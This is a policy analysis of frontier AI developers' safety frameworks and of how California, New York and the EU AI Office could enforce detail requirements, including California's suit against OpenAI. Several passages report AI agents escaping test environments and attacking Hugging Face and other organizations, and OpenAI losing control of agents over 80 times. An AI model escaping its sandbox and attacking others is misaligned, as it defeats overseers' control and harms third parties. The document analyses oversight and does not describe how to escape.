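| xAI, August 2025 | Procedure: "more than one hundred deaths" | Procedure: "critical steps in major risk scenarios" | Mentioned: "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Mentioned: "may also provide" | Mentioned: "appropriate information security standards" |

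Every developer covered all five matters, even in 2025, so a law requiring frameworks to cover them added little for these companies. Most of the grades are "procedure", which is roughly the level of detail the state laws require on most topics.

SB 53 may have had more effect on incident response. In 2025, SaferAI gave Google DeepMind and Meta scores of 10% or less for escalation procedures. The California law now requires both companies to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

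The 2026 documents are more specific in some areas and less specific in others. Anthropic's voluntary policy became more specific on thresholds and mitigations but less specific on security, where it refers readers to other documents for details. OpenAI's compliance framework is less specific than its Preparedness Framework on thresholds and third parties, and slightly more specific on security. The grades in the table measure how clear a framework is, not how much protection it offers, so they don't reflect the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment.

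The Future of Life Institute's newer scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The 2025 grades for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may therefore be too low. But the frameworks still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority, according to the institute, which considered Anthropic's comparatively detailed. SaferAI had found much the same gaps in the earlier versions.

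### What the comparison can show about cause

The best evidence that the laws changed the frameworks is wording that a company would be unlikely to have chosen otherwise. OpenAI's framework uses the same figures as the legal texts, 50 deaths and $1 billion, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and to assess its framework at least every 12 months. Both periods come from the legal texts. Where those texts use less exact words, such as "appropriate", OpenAI does too. This is only one company's document, but it suggests that developers' commitments are about as precise as the legal requirements behind them.

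It is much harder to tell whether the laws made anything vaguer. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment soon after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory that a legal duty to keep promises discourages companies from making them. But Anthropic attributed the change to competition, and by then it had a separate compliance framework, so it had less legal reason to worry about what its voluntary policy said.

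New capabilities are another possible cause. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer in that position has a reason to rewrite the threshold even without a law.

Anthropic had also loosened exact promises before either SB 53 or the EU Code existed. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and concluded from this and a few other lapses that its policies needed more flexibility. Embarrassment or inconvenience can evidently lead a company to abandon exact promises without any threat of a fine. The changes at xAI and Google DeepMind also came before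 SB 53 became law, though after the EU published its Code. If frameworks were already becoming looser, a looser framework in 2026 might only continue that trend.

The legal incentive may show up mainly in the use of two documents. A company can put what the law requires in one and its more ambitious or experimental plans in the other, which it can revise more freely. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the most important risks. OpenAI writes that its voluntary policy goes beyond legal requirements and uses different definitions. Neither company gives liability as its reason. Both explanations are plausible, but the arrangement still leaves some of the companies' most informative promises in the document with less legal force.

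A better test would include companies that the laws do not cover. SaferAI designed its criteria for repeated use, so it could grade all twelve companies again and compare the five largest developers with smaller ones such as Cohere and Naver. The comparison would be rough, because smaller companies also face less competition at the frontier and fewer new dangers. New York's law will allow a cleaner comparison, because from January 1, 2027, it requires the same large developers to describe the same ten topics "in detail". If they add detail to topics they covered briefly in late 2026, the law's wording will be the most likely reason, provided they make the changes within a few months and no major new model appears in between.

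## How a state could find a framework too vague

New York's phrase "in detail" will have an effect only if someone can object when a framework lacks detail. Neither California nor New York gives any official the job of approving frameworks, so a developer publishes its own. If the framework is too vague, the state has to sue after publication, and no state appears to have done so yet.

### Who can sue, and for how much

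Section 22757.15 of SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document", report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework, or when it makes a prohibited misleading statement. A case about vagueness would rest on the words "compliant document", because a framework that doesn't describe the ten topics SB 53 requires isn't compliant.

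It is unclear how many violations a vague framework would count as. The penalty is for the document, so ten thin entries would probably count as one violation. SB 53 also has no daily penalty, although a court could treat the violation as more severe if the developer took a long time to fix the text.

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act lists the same four violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act rules out private lawsuits, so a watchdog group that finds a framework too vague can only complain to the attorney general.

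The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services cannot impose these penalties. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false registration details, and it can collect unpaid fees. It can also accept federal rules as alternative standards for incident reporting, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, but it has no similar power to approve frameworks.

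The office's more important power is to make rules. Section 1429 authorizes rules to implement the act "as needed", which seems to cover a rule explaining how much detail "in detail" requires. The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Until it adopts such a requirement, its staff may have to read the frameworks on the companies' websites.

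Illinois will have no framework duty to enforce until 2028, although Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives 2027 as the start date of the Illinois law.

The penalty sections in California and New York do not mention ordering a developer to rewrite its framework. A developer could in principle pay the penalty and keep its wording, though in New York a second violation could cost three times as much. An attorney general who wanted a rewrite would probably need another statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to stop an unlawful practice.

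### The case that a vague framework describes nothing

A state would find it easiest to challenge an entry that mostly repeats the statute. Describing something means telling readers what distinguishes it, and an entry that is equally true of every developer doesn't do that. A rough test is whether a competitor could copy the entry into its own framework without making a false statement. Any company could copy "we assess our models using methods we consider suitable", but few could copy an account of a particular committee, its tests and its reporting lines.

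The state could also argue that courts avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, and that the list of ten topics would be pointless if a developer could comply by repeating it. The redaction rules support this argument, because legislators would have had little need for them if they expected frameworks to contain nothing to redact. A developer that can lawfully redact a sensitive detail also has a weaker excuse for leaving it out of the framework.

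The state's best evidence would probably come from the developer's own files, because how a developer approaches its thresholds is a question of fact. Suppose a subpoena turns up the imaginary developer's internal memo with its 20-point pass mark, while the published framework says only that a committee looks for "significant" help. The attorney general could argue that the company described a different approach from the one it uses. A judge would find that easier to decide than whether a paragraph contains enough detail.

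The same argument would fail against a developer whose committee actually decides case by case, because the vague text would accurately describe its practice. This gives companies an incentive not to write down pass marks, even internally.

### The developer's defence

In California, the developer would first point to the word "approaches", then note that legislators had considered the phrase "in specific detail" and dropped it. New York's wording rules out most of that argument but still doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

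The lack of a standard supports a fair notice defence. Under the US Constitution, the government cannot punish a company for breaking a rule that didn't make clear what it required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside a regulator's orders against broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice that brief swearing and nudity could break its rules. A developer would argue that it could not have known that one paragraph on thresholds was too short, particularly if competitors had written much the same and no official had objected.

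This defence is weaker than it sounds. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in economic regulation than in other laws, partly because businesses can consult the law in advance and may be able to ask an agency what it means. New York has an agency that could define "in detail" by rule, which would remove most of the defence. California's SB 53 gives no agency that power, but the state's attorney general could still send a developer a warning letter and sue only if it left its framework unchanged.

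A New York developer might also quote Governor Hochul's complaint that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". That would probably help the state more, because the 2026 amendments addressed her concerns, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The developer could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to make companies speak. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) allows states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the reports would make them express opinions on contested questions.

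A developer could say that deciding when a catastrophic risk becomes unacceptable is at least as contested. The state would reply that it only wants an account of the company's procedures, and that whether a company encrypts its model weights is a matter of fact. On this view, more exact requirements might be easier to defend than vague ones, because a company's pass mark is a fact, while a general account of its approach to catastrophe is closer to an opinion. But a longer list of exact facts would also be more burdensome to produce.

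No court appears to have applied these cases to a safety framework. An attorney general therefore has reason to choose the first case carefully, because losing on constitutional grounds could weaken the content requirement for every developer. A one-page framework that repeats the statute would be a much safer test than a twenty-page one that relies on the word "significant".

### When vague text is also misleading

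A state could also challenge vague text under its ban on materially false or misleading statements. New York's ban covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. California's ban is nearly identical.

The ban applies only when a framework's words don't match the facts. Vague words fit many different facts, so they are harder to prove false than exact ones. They can still mislead, because readers reasonably infer that a company promising "appropriate safeguards" has some and has thought about whether they work. The ban usually doesn't cover a complete omission, since a framework that never mentions outside evaluators makes no statement about them.

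Even a misleading statement is lawful if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The same sentence can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what the developer knew when it wrote it. Suppose a developer's framework says, "We apply appropriate safeguards against biological misuse."

| What the developer knows | Is the sentence misleading? | Does the exception protect it? |
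| --- | --- | --- |
| It has no such safeguards | Yes | No |
| Its own testers have reported that the filters rarely work | Probably | Probably not |
| It has never tested the filters but sincerely trusts them | Perhaps | Doubtful, because the belief may be unreasonable |
| It has tested the filters and sincerely considers weak protection sufficient | Probably not | Probably, if it needs the exception |

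A safety expert might find the last case the most alarming, because the protection is weak and the developer knows how weak it is. The sentence still does not violate the ban, because it states an honest opinion and the ban does not require opinions to be sound.

The exception applies only to statements. A developer can still violate the law by failing to publish a compliant document, even if it sincerely believes one page is enough. The exception also doesn't cover a developer that breaks its own framework by honest mistake.

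### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Nobody has tested these arguments in court, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives some idea of how a case might go. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards that its framework required at the "high" cybersecurity level. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company was treating the model as "High" without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

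OpenAI had other protections, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, as Fortune (2026) reported when the model came out on February 5. These protections did not settle whether OpenAI had met the disputed requirement.

OpenAI argued that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to a later Fortune article (2026), OpenAI said it had used the safety report published with the model to clarify the intent of the ambiguous wording.

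If the safety report's clarification added a condition that the framework did not contain, OpenAI arguably changed its framework through another document, which could trigger SB 53's 30-day rule on material changes. If the framework already contained the condition, the report changed nothing, but OpenAI then has to show that an ordinary reader could have found it. OpenAI's position depends on this second reading, which Nathan Calvin of Encode, who thought the text was clear, disputed.

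The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated its framework, not that the framework was too vague. A court hearing that claim would have to decide whether to interpret an ambiguous promise in favour of the state or OpenAI. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state because OpenAI wrote the framework. They tend to interpret laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. A framework resembles both a contract and a law, because the company writes it and the law makes it binding, and there is no settled rule for interpreting it.

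If courts accepted any reasonable reading the developer proposed, ambiguity would be a strong defence. A developer that relied on a reasonable reading could also claim the good-faith exception for its public statement that it had complied. Courts could limit this by giving little weight to readings a developer first published when it needed them for its defence.

An attorney general could also make two alternative claims. Either the clause is clear and the developer broke it, or it is so unclear that the framework fails to describe how the developer applies its mitigations. A developer that answered the first claim by calling its own wording ambiguous would be supporting the second. The second claim would be fairly weak in California, where OpenAI could say that it had described its approach and left one condition unclear. It would be stronger in New York, where a framework must describe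 "in detail" how the company handles the matter, because that includes when a safeguard applies.

No enforcement action over the release has become public. In May, OpenAI published a compliance framework without an equivalent of the disputed clause. OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving it out, but a company can evidently eliminate ambiguity in its framework by dropping the ambiguous commitment.

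### California's suit against OpenAI

A similar dispute arose in July 2026, after agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards before development can continue. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. Outsiders could not settle the question because the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

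This time, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and, around the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice adds that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. That month Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

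Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, so a claim under it can rest on violations of other statutes. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds much like a breach of the adherence duty.

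The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with restitution and the surrender of profits. One maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million, equals 400 violations at that rate, but a case about repeated public statements could involve many more. The state also wants court orders that change how OpenAI operates, which SB 53's penalty section does not provide for.

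The older Unfair Competition Law may also be better suited than SB 53 to challenging vague assurances. The complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public it had "appropriate safeguards", and that these statements were misleading because the company knew its test environment was flawed and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Under the older law, California courts generally ask whether a statement is likely to deceive the public, and a company's good faith is not usually a defence. Under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, OpenAI could argue that it spoke reasonably and in good faith. OpenAI can still argue that "appropriate" is too general for anyone to rely on.

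OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The investigation also suggests that the internal files needed for a vagueness case may be hard to obtain. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27. An attorney general who struggles to get records of actual attacks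 may also struggle to get a memo about a pass mark.

### New York's preparations

*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the first full-time appointment to New York's new AI oversight office in September. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, opened its registration portal on November 10, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's office, to lead the unit and was still recruiting the rest of its staff.

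As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have proposed any rule on what a framework must contain, so developers will probably have to interpret "in detail" for themselves when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. That may be harder to do by rule than defining "in detail". Section 1429 lets the office implement the existing act and consider further reporting and publication requirements, but the act does not require a kill switch. The office would have a stronger legal basis for asking developers to describe in their frameworks whether they can shut a model down, and how quickly.

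## How the EU AI Office assesses signatories' frameworks

The AI Office has an advantage over state regulators because signatories must send it their frameworks unredacted. It is part of the European Commission, which can also question developers, test their models and fine them without going to court first. But neither the Code nor the AI Act sets out a procedure for approving or rejecting a framework. If the AI Office finds a framework too vague, it must use general powers over developers and their models.

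### Three judgments that share the word "adequate"

News that something about the Code is "adequate" is easy to misread, because the word covers three separate judgments.

The Commission and the AI Board have judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Their decision covers the Code's text, so a company can't cite it as approval of its own framework.

At least once a year, each signatory also assesses whether its own framework is adequate. The Code's notification rule covers the framework and its updates but not this assessment, so the AI Office may have to ask for it. This gap is unfortunate because the assessment is where a company must record any failures to follow its framework.

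The AI Office judges for itself whether a signatory's framework meets the Code and whether the developer is meeting its duties under the Act. This assessment has no set form or deadline, and its result is not published. The Act has no equivalent of a deficiency finding, in which a regulator formally decides that a firm's plan is inadequate and must be corrected. The AI Office can remain unconvinced by a framework that follows an approved Code and has passed the developer's own review, and the public might never find out.

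### Informal exchange comes first

If the imaginary developer signed the Code and submitted the procedural version of its biological weapons clause, the clause's tier would breach Measure 4.1 on the strict reading of "measurable", because the clause lets a committee decide what counts as significant help.

The Code sets no deadline for the AI Office to object, and the developer doesn't need a reply before releasing its model, so a lack of objection doesn't mean the Office has given its approval.

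The AI Office will most likely respond with a technical compliance dialogue, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice" in its FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office has held these dialogues since the Act's duties took effect in August 2025, and it planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after it gained formal powers on August 2, 2026.

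The European Commission also wrote in its general FAQ that it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not fully implement every commitment immediately after signing. A company would struggle to rely on that now, more than a year after the Code came out. However, developers generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

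In the dialogue, the AI Office might ask what result would persuade the committee. If the developer admits that an internal memo sets a 20-point pass mark, it can copy the number into the framework and add a changelog entry. This would be a good outcome, reached quickly and without lawyers. But the developer might instead persuade the AI Office that a committee's considered judgment counts as a measurement. That looser reading could then become accepted practice without anyone outside the dialogue being able to challenge it.

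A question that affects many companies could go to the Signatory Taskforce, which Werner (2026) describes in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The AI Office chairs it, and most signatories have joined. Members discuss how to apply the Code and may comment on guidance documents. They meet at least once a year, and the AI Office publishes high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality.

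The taskforce doesn't grade individual frameworks, but it could agree on a common meaning for "measurable" so that the AI Office doesn't have to debate the term with every developer. However, the taskforce's members are the companies being assessed, and most of them would benefit from a flexible meaning. The AI Office still decides what guidance to issue, so it can consider their views without adopting them.

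### Requesting documents and testing the model

If discussions with a developer fail, the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation the developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

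The imaginary developer might have to hand over its committee's minutes, the trial results behind its last few releases and any written criteria, including the memo. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a new one and then fine the company if it still does not respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from August 2026.

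Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself when the documents are insufficient or after the Scientific Panel warns of systemic risk (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The panel is a body of independent experts that supports the AI Office.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, to access the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

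An evaluation tests the model, but the fault here is in the framework. If the experts run the biology trial and find a gap of 26 points, they will have shown that this risk can be measured and that the committee approved a model that should have worried it. If they find a gap of 3 points, the AI Office has much less reason to object to the tier's wording, even though it is just as vague as before. Evaluations are therefore good at exposing vague wording that already hides a danger, but they do less about wording that might hide one later.

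### Required measures, commitments and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to take measures ranging from complying with its obligations to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

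Binding commitments look like the best remedy for a vague tier, because they can be as exact as the two sides agree to make them. The imaginary developer could commit to its 20-point trigger and 95% filter test, which would then be much harder to abandon than an ordinary clause in its framework.

The Commission may find it harder to impose such wording on an unwilling developer. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the provision that lets it require steps towards compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and legal representatives, but not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The separate power to require mitigations applies only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A developer could argue that neither power lets the Commission order it to rewrite a tier merely because it is poorly worded.

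The Commission could still treat the problem as a breach of Article 55 and fine the developer. To do so, it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 30 billion could be fined up to EUR 900 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. In setting the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments made under a code of practice.

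Under the July regulation, the Commission can use its investigative powers before opening proceedings. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its binding commitments or if the Commission closed the case based on misleading information.

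A developer is unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting out the deadline. The Commission has five years to impose one, and for continuing conduct the period starts only when the conduct stops. Each information request or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a general limit of ten years. In urgent cases the Commission can act before opening proceedings, even to keep a model off the market, if it sees an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. A vague risk tier alone would be very unlikely to justify such action.

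### When a breach of the Code becomes a breach of law

Breaking the Code isn't an offence in itself. The hypothetical developer breaches its commitments as a signatory as soon as it confirms a framework with an unmeasurable tier. Whether it has also broken the law depends on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't mention tiers or frameworks.

The Commission could argue that a developer hasn't assessed a risk if it ran tests but can't say what result would be dangerous. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) would support this argument. In its recitals, signatories recognize that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, which a committee's impression of what is "significant" will rarely do.

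The developer would reply that the Code is only one way to comply, and that its own committee made an assessment in the ordinary sense when it looked at real trial results and reached a decision. This defence is respectable only if the committee's decisions were sensible, so the case would probably depend more on what the company did than on what it wrote.

A developer can reach clearer legal trouble through its conduct during the procedure.

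| What the imaginary developer does | Has it broken the Code? | Has it broken the law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms a framework with an unmeasurable tier | Yes, on the strict reading | Uncertain |
| Declines to change the tier in an informal dialogue | Yes, for the same reason | Still uncertain |
| Releases a model with a 26-point gap and ordinary filters | Yes | Probably, because it has not mitigated the risk |
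| Tells the Commission in a formal reply that it has no pass mark, although it has one | Yes | Yes, whether or not the tier itself was lawful |
| Refuses access to its model for an evaluation | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |

A breach of the Code may sometimes have no legal consequence. Signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But the Act exempts research activities, and lawyers disagree about how far that exemption extends to a company's internal tests. A signatory that ignored its own framework during such a test might therefore face no penalty, even if it admitted doing so.

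### What reviewers may look for

The Commission has published little that shows how its staff would read a framework. The most useful document so far is its October 28, 2026 study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The study covers Commitment 8, on who manages systemic risk within a company, and focuses on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification.

Measure 8.1 requires a developer to define and allocate four responsibilities and to describe in its framework how it has done so. Oversight means supervising the whole risk management process. Ownership means managing the risks that arise from one's own work, such as research or product development. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on them. Assurance means independently checking that the process works.

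The study interprets these terms the way European lawyers usually do, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which holds that lawyers should read a provision so that it has a practical effect. The study then relates the measures to best practices in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

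A developer could easily write a sentence that would fail any serious check against the four responsibilities:

> Our leadership team is responsible for managing systemic risk.

An invented alternative shows how little it would cost to do better:

> The board's risk committee oversees systemic risk. The heads of research and product are responsible for the risks their teams create. The chief risk officer, who has no role in research or product development, monitors those risks and advises on them. Internal audit reports to the board each year on whether this system works.

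The second text lets a reviewer identify who holds each responsibility and whether the person monitoring the risks also manages the work that creates them. Measure 8.1 calls for companies to separate those two jobs. A checklist suits this subject because a company already knows who its executives are. A checklist for biological risk tiers would be much harder to write because nobody is sure which tests will still be informative in two years.

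The method of interpretation is easier to apply here. It favors the strict reading of "measurable" in Measure 4.1, mainly because *effet utile* counts against a reading that gives the word almost no effect. The developer's best counterargument would be proportionality, which might work for a weak model but not for one near the frontier.

A signatory can depart from the study's checklist and still comply, because the study isn't a law or a Commission decision. Nor is it the formal guidance that the AI Office can issue on concepts in the Code, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the Act. Still, a company would need a good explanation for ignoring a checklist published by the Commission, and would be hard to accuse of negligence if it had followed it.

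### Signatories, xAI and Meta

The European Commission says it will focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that signatories benefit from increased trust. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the matters that chapter covers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but its safety framework has the same status as those of OpenAI and Google.

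Meta has not signed the Code, so it has no duty under it to set measurable tiers. It still has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with those in the Code. In 2025, Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, and in a gap analysis Meta would have to explain why that test serves the same purpose as a measurable tier.

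Companies outside the Code may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work, but they have fewer commitments they could breach. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office changes the Code, each company can decide whether to sign the new version. The risk of losing signatories probably discourages the AI Office from interpreting the Code very strictly. However, a company that left in protest would still be subject to Article 55 and would attract more scrutiny from the AI Office.

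Signing the Code has not spared companies from requests about safety incidents. Reports name only two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, and both are signatories. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission's first requests did not go to every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them.

### Staff and expertise

A Commission official said in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which graded twelve frameworks in 2025, said only about 35 staff worked on enforcement and argued that they should focus on the few companies with the most capable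 models. A report by the nonprofit Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office can also draw on outside help. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Scientific Panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University has become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may prove the most valuable source for judging frameworks, since an employee could reveal that a company uses an exact threshold internally while its framework says only that a committee will decide.

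The AI Office's staff shortage matters more for some tasks than for others, and the office has enough people to catch vagueness. If all 21 signatories submitted 40-page frameworks, one person could read the 840 pages in a few weeks and list every risk tier that lacks a test.

Checking whether a clear plan is adequate, or whether a company's reported results are true, takes far more work. Repeating the imaginary developer's trial would mean recruiting 60 people and paying experts to score their plans, for one risk from one model. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

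### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission, including the AI Office, does not appear to have published any information request, finding or statement about whether a particular signatory's framework is adequate. The AI Office doesn't publish its dialogues or the full text of its requests, so it may well have criticized frameworks in private. If it has, other developers cannot learn from the criticism.

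The Commission sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen later listed three topics: security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. A framework should cover much of this, but the public descriptions of the requests concern what companies do, not how precisely their frameworks describe it.

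In the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that the Commission had then demanded information from both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited by Constantin. This is the closest thing to a public verdict on a developer's documents, though it concerned the incidents and not the frameworks.

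According to Uuk, by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. With the last question, the Commission was close to asking about the frameworks themselves. A serious enough incident would oblige a signatory to reassess its framework early, and the AI Office could ask to see the result.

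Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to investigate both companies and could open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would test the limits of the research exemption. Google disclosed a similar incident in September, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, so those limits will matter beyond the two companies.

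If the Commission opens a case, the frameworks could become evidence, because investigators could compare any specific promise about isolating test environments with what happened.

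## Outside reviewers as judges of a framework

Investigators tend to read a framework after something has gone wrong. An outside reviewer could find its weaknesses earlier and do work that regulators lack the staff for. But "third-party review" can mean testing a model, auditing whether a developer followed its framework, or judging whether the framework is good enough. Most existing rules cover only the first two.

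### Testing, auditing and judging

For the imaginary developer's biological weapons clause, a tester would run the trial on the model and report the gap between the two groups. An auditor would check the company's records to see whether it ran the trial before release and strengthened its filters when it had promised to. Someone judging the framework would ask whether 20 points is a sensible trigger.

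| Reviewer's job | "Appropriate safeguards" | 20-point trigger | 60-point trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test the model | Measures a gap, with no pass mark to compare it to | Compares the gap with 20 | Compares the gap with 60 |
| Audit compliance | Can hardly find a breach | Checks the trial and filter records | Checks the same records, and may report full compliance |
| Judge the framework | Should object that the clause is unclear | Can debate whether 20 is right | Should reject the clause |

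Vague wording causes the most trouble for auditors, because they have to compare what the company did with some criterion. American accountants' standards for this kind of work call for criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete, and "appropriate safeguards" is not measurable. An auditor who followed those standards would have to turn down the job or ask the developer to rewrite the clause. A duty to hire an auditor can therefore lead a developer to write a more detailed framework, even where the law's list of topics does not.

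The same duty also gives a developer a reason to write less, because an auditor might report the company for breaking any precise promise. The effect depends largely on whether the auditor has to report unclear text, as the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required. An auditor who only has to say whether the company followed its framework can approve the one-line clause after a brief look at the filters.

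### Existing duties and voluntary arrangements

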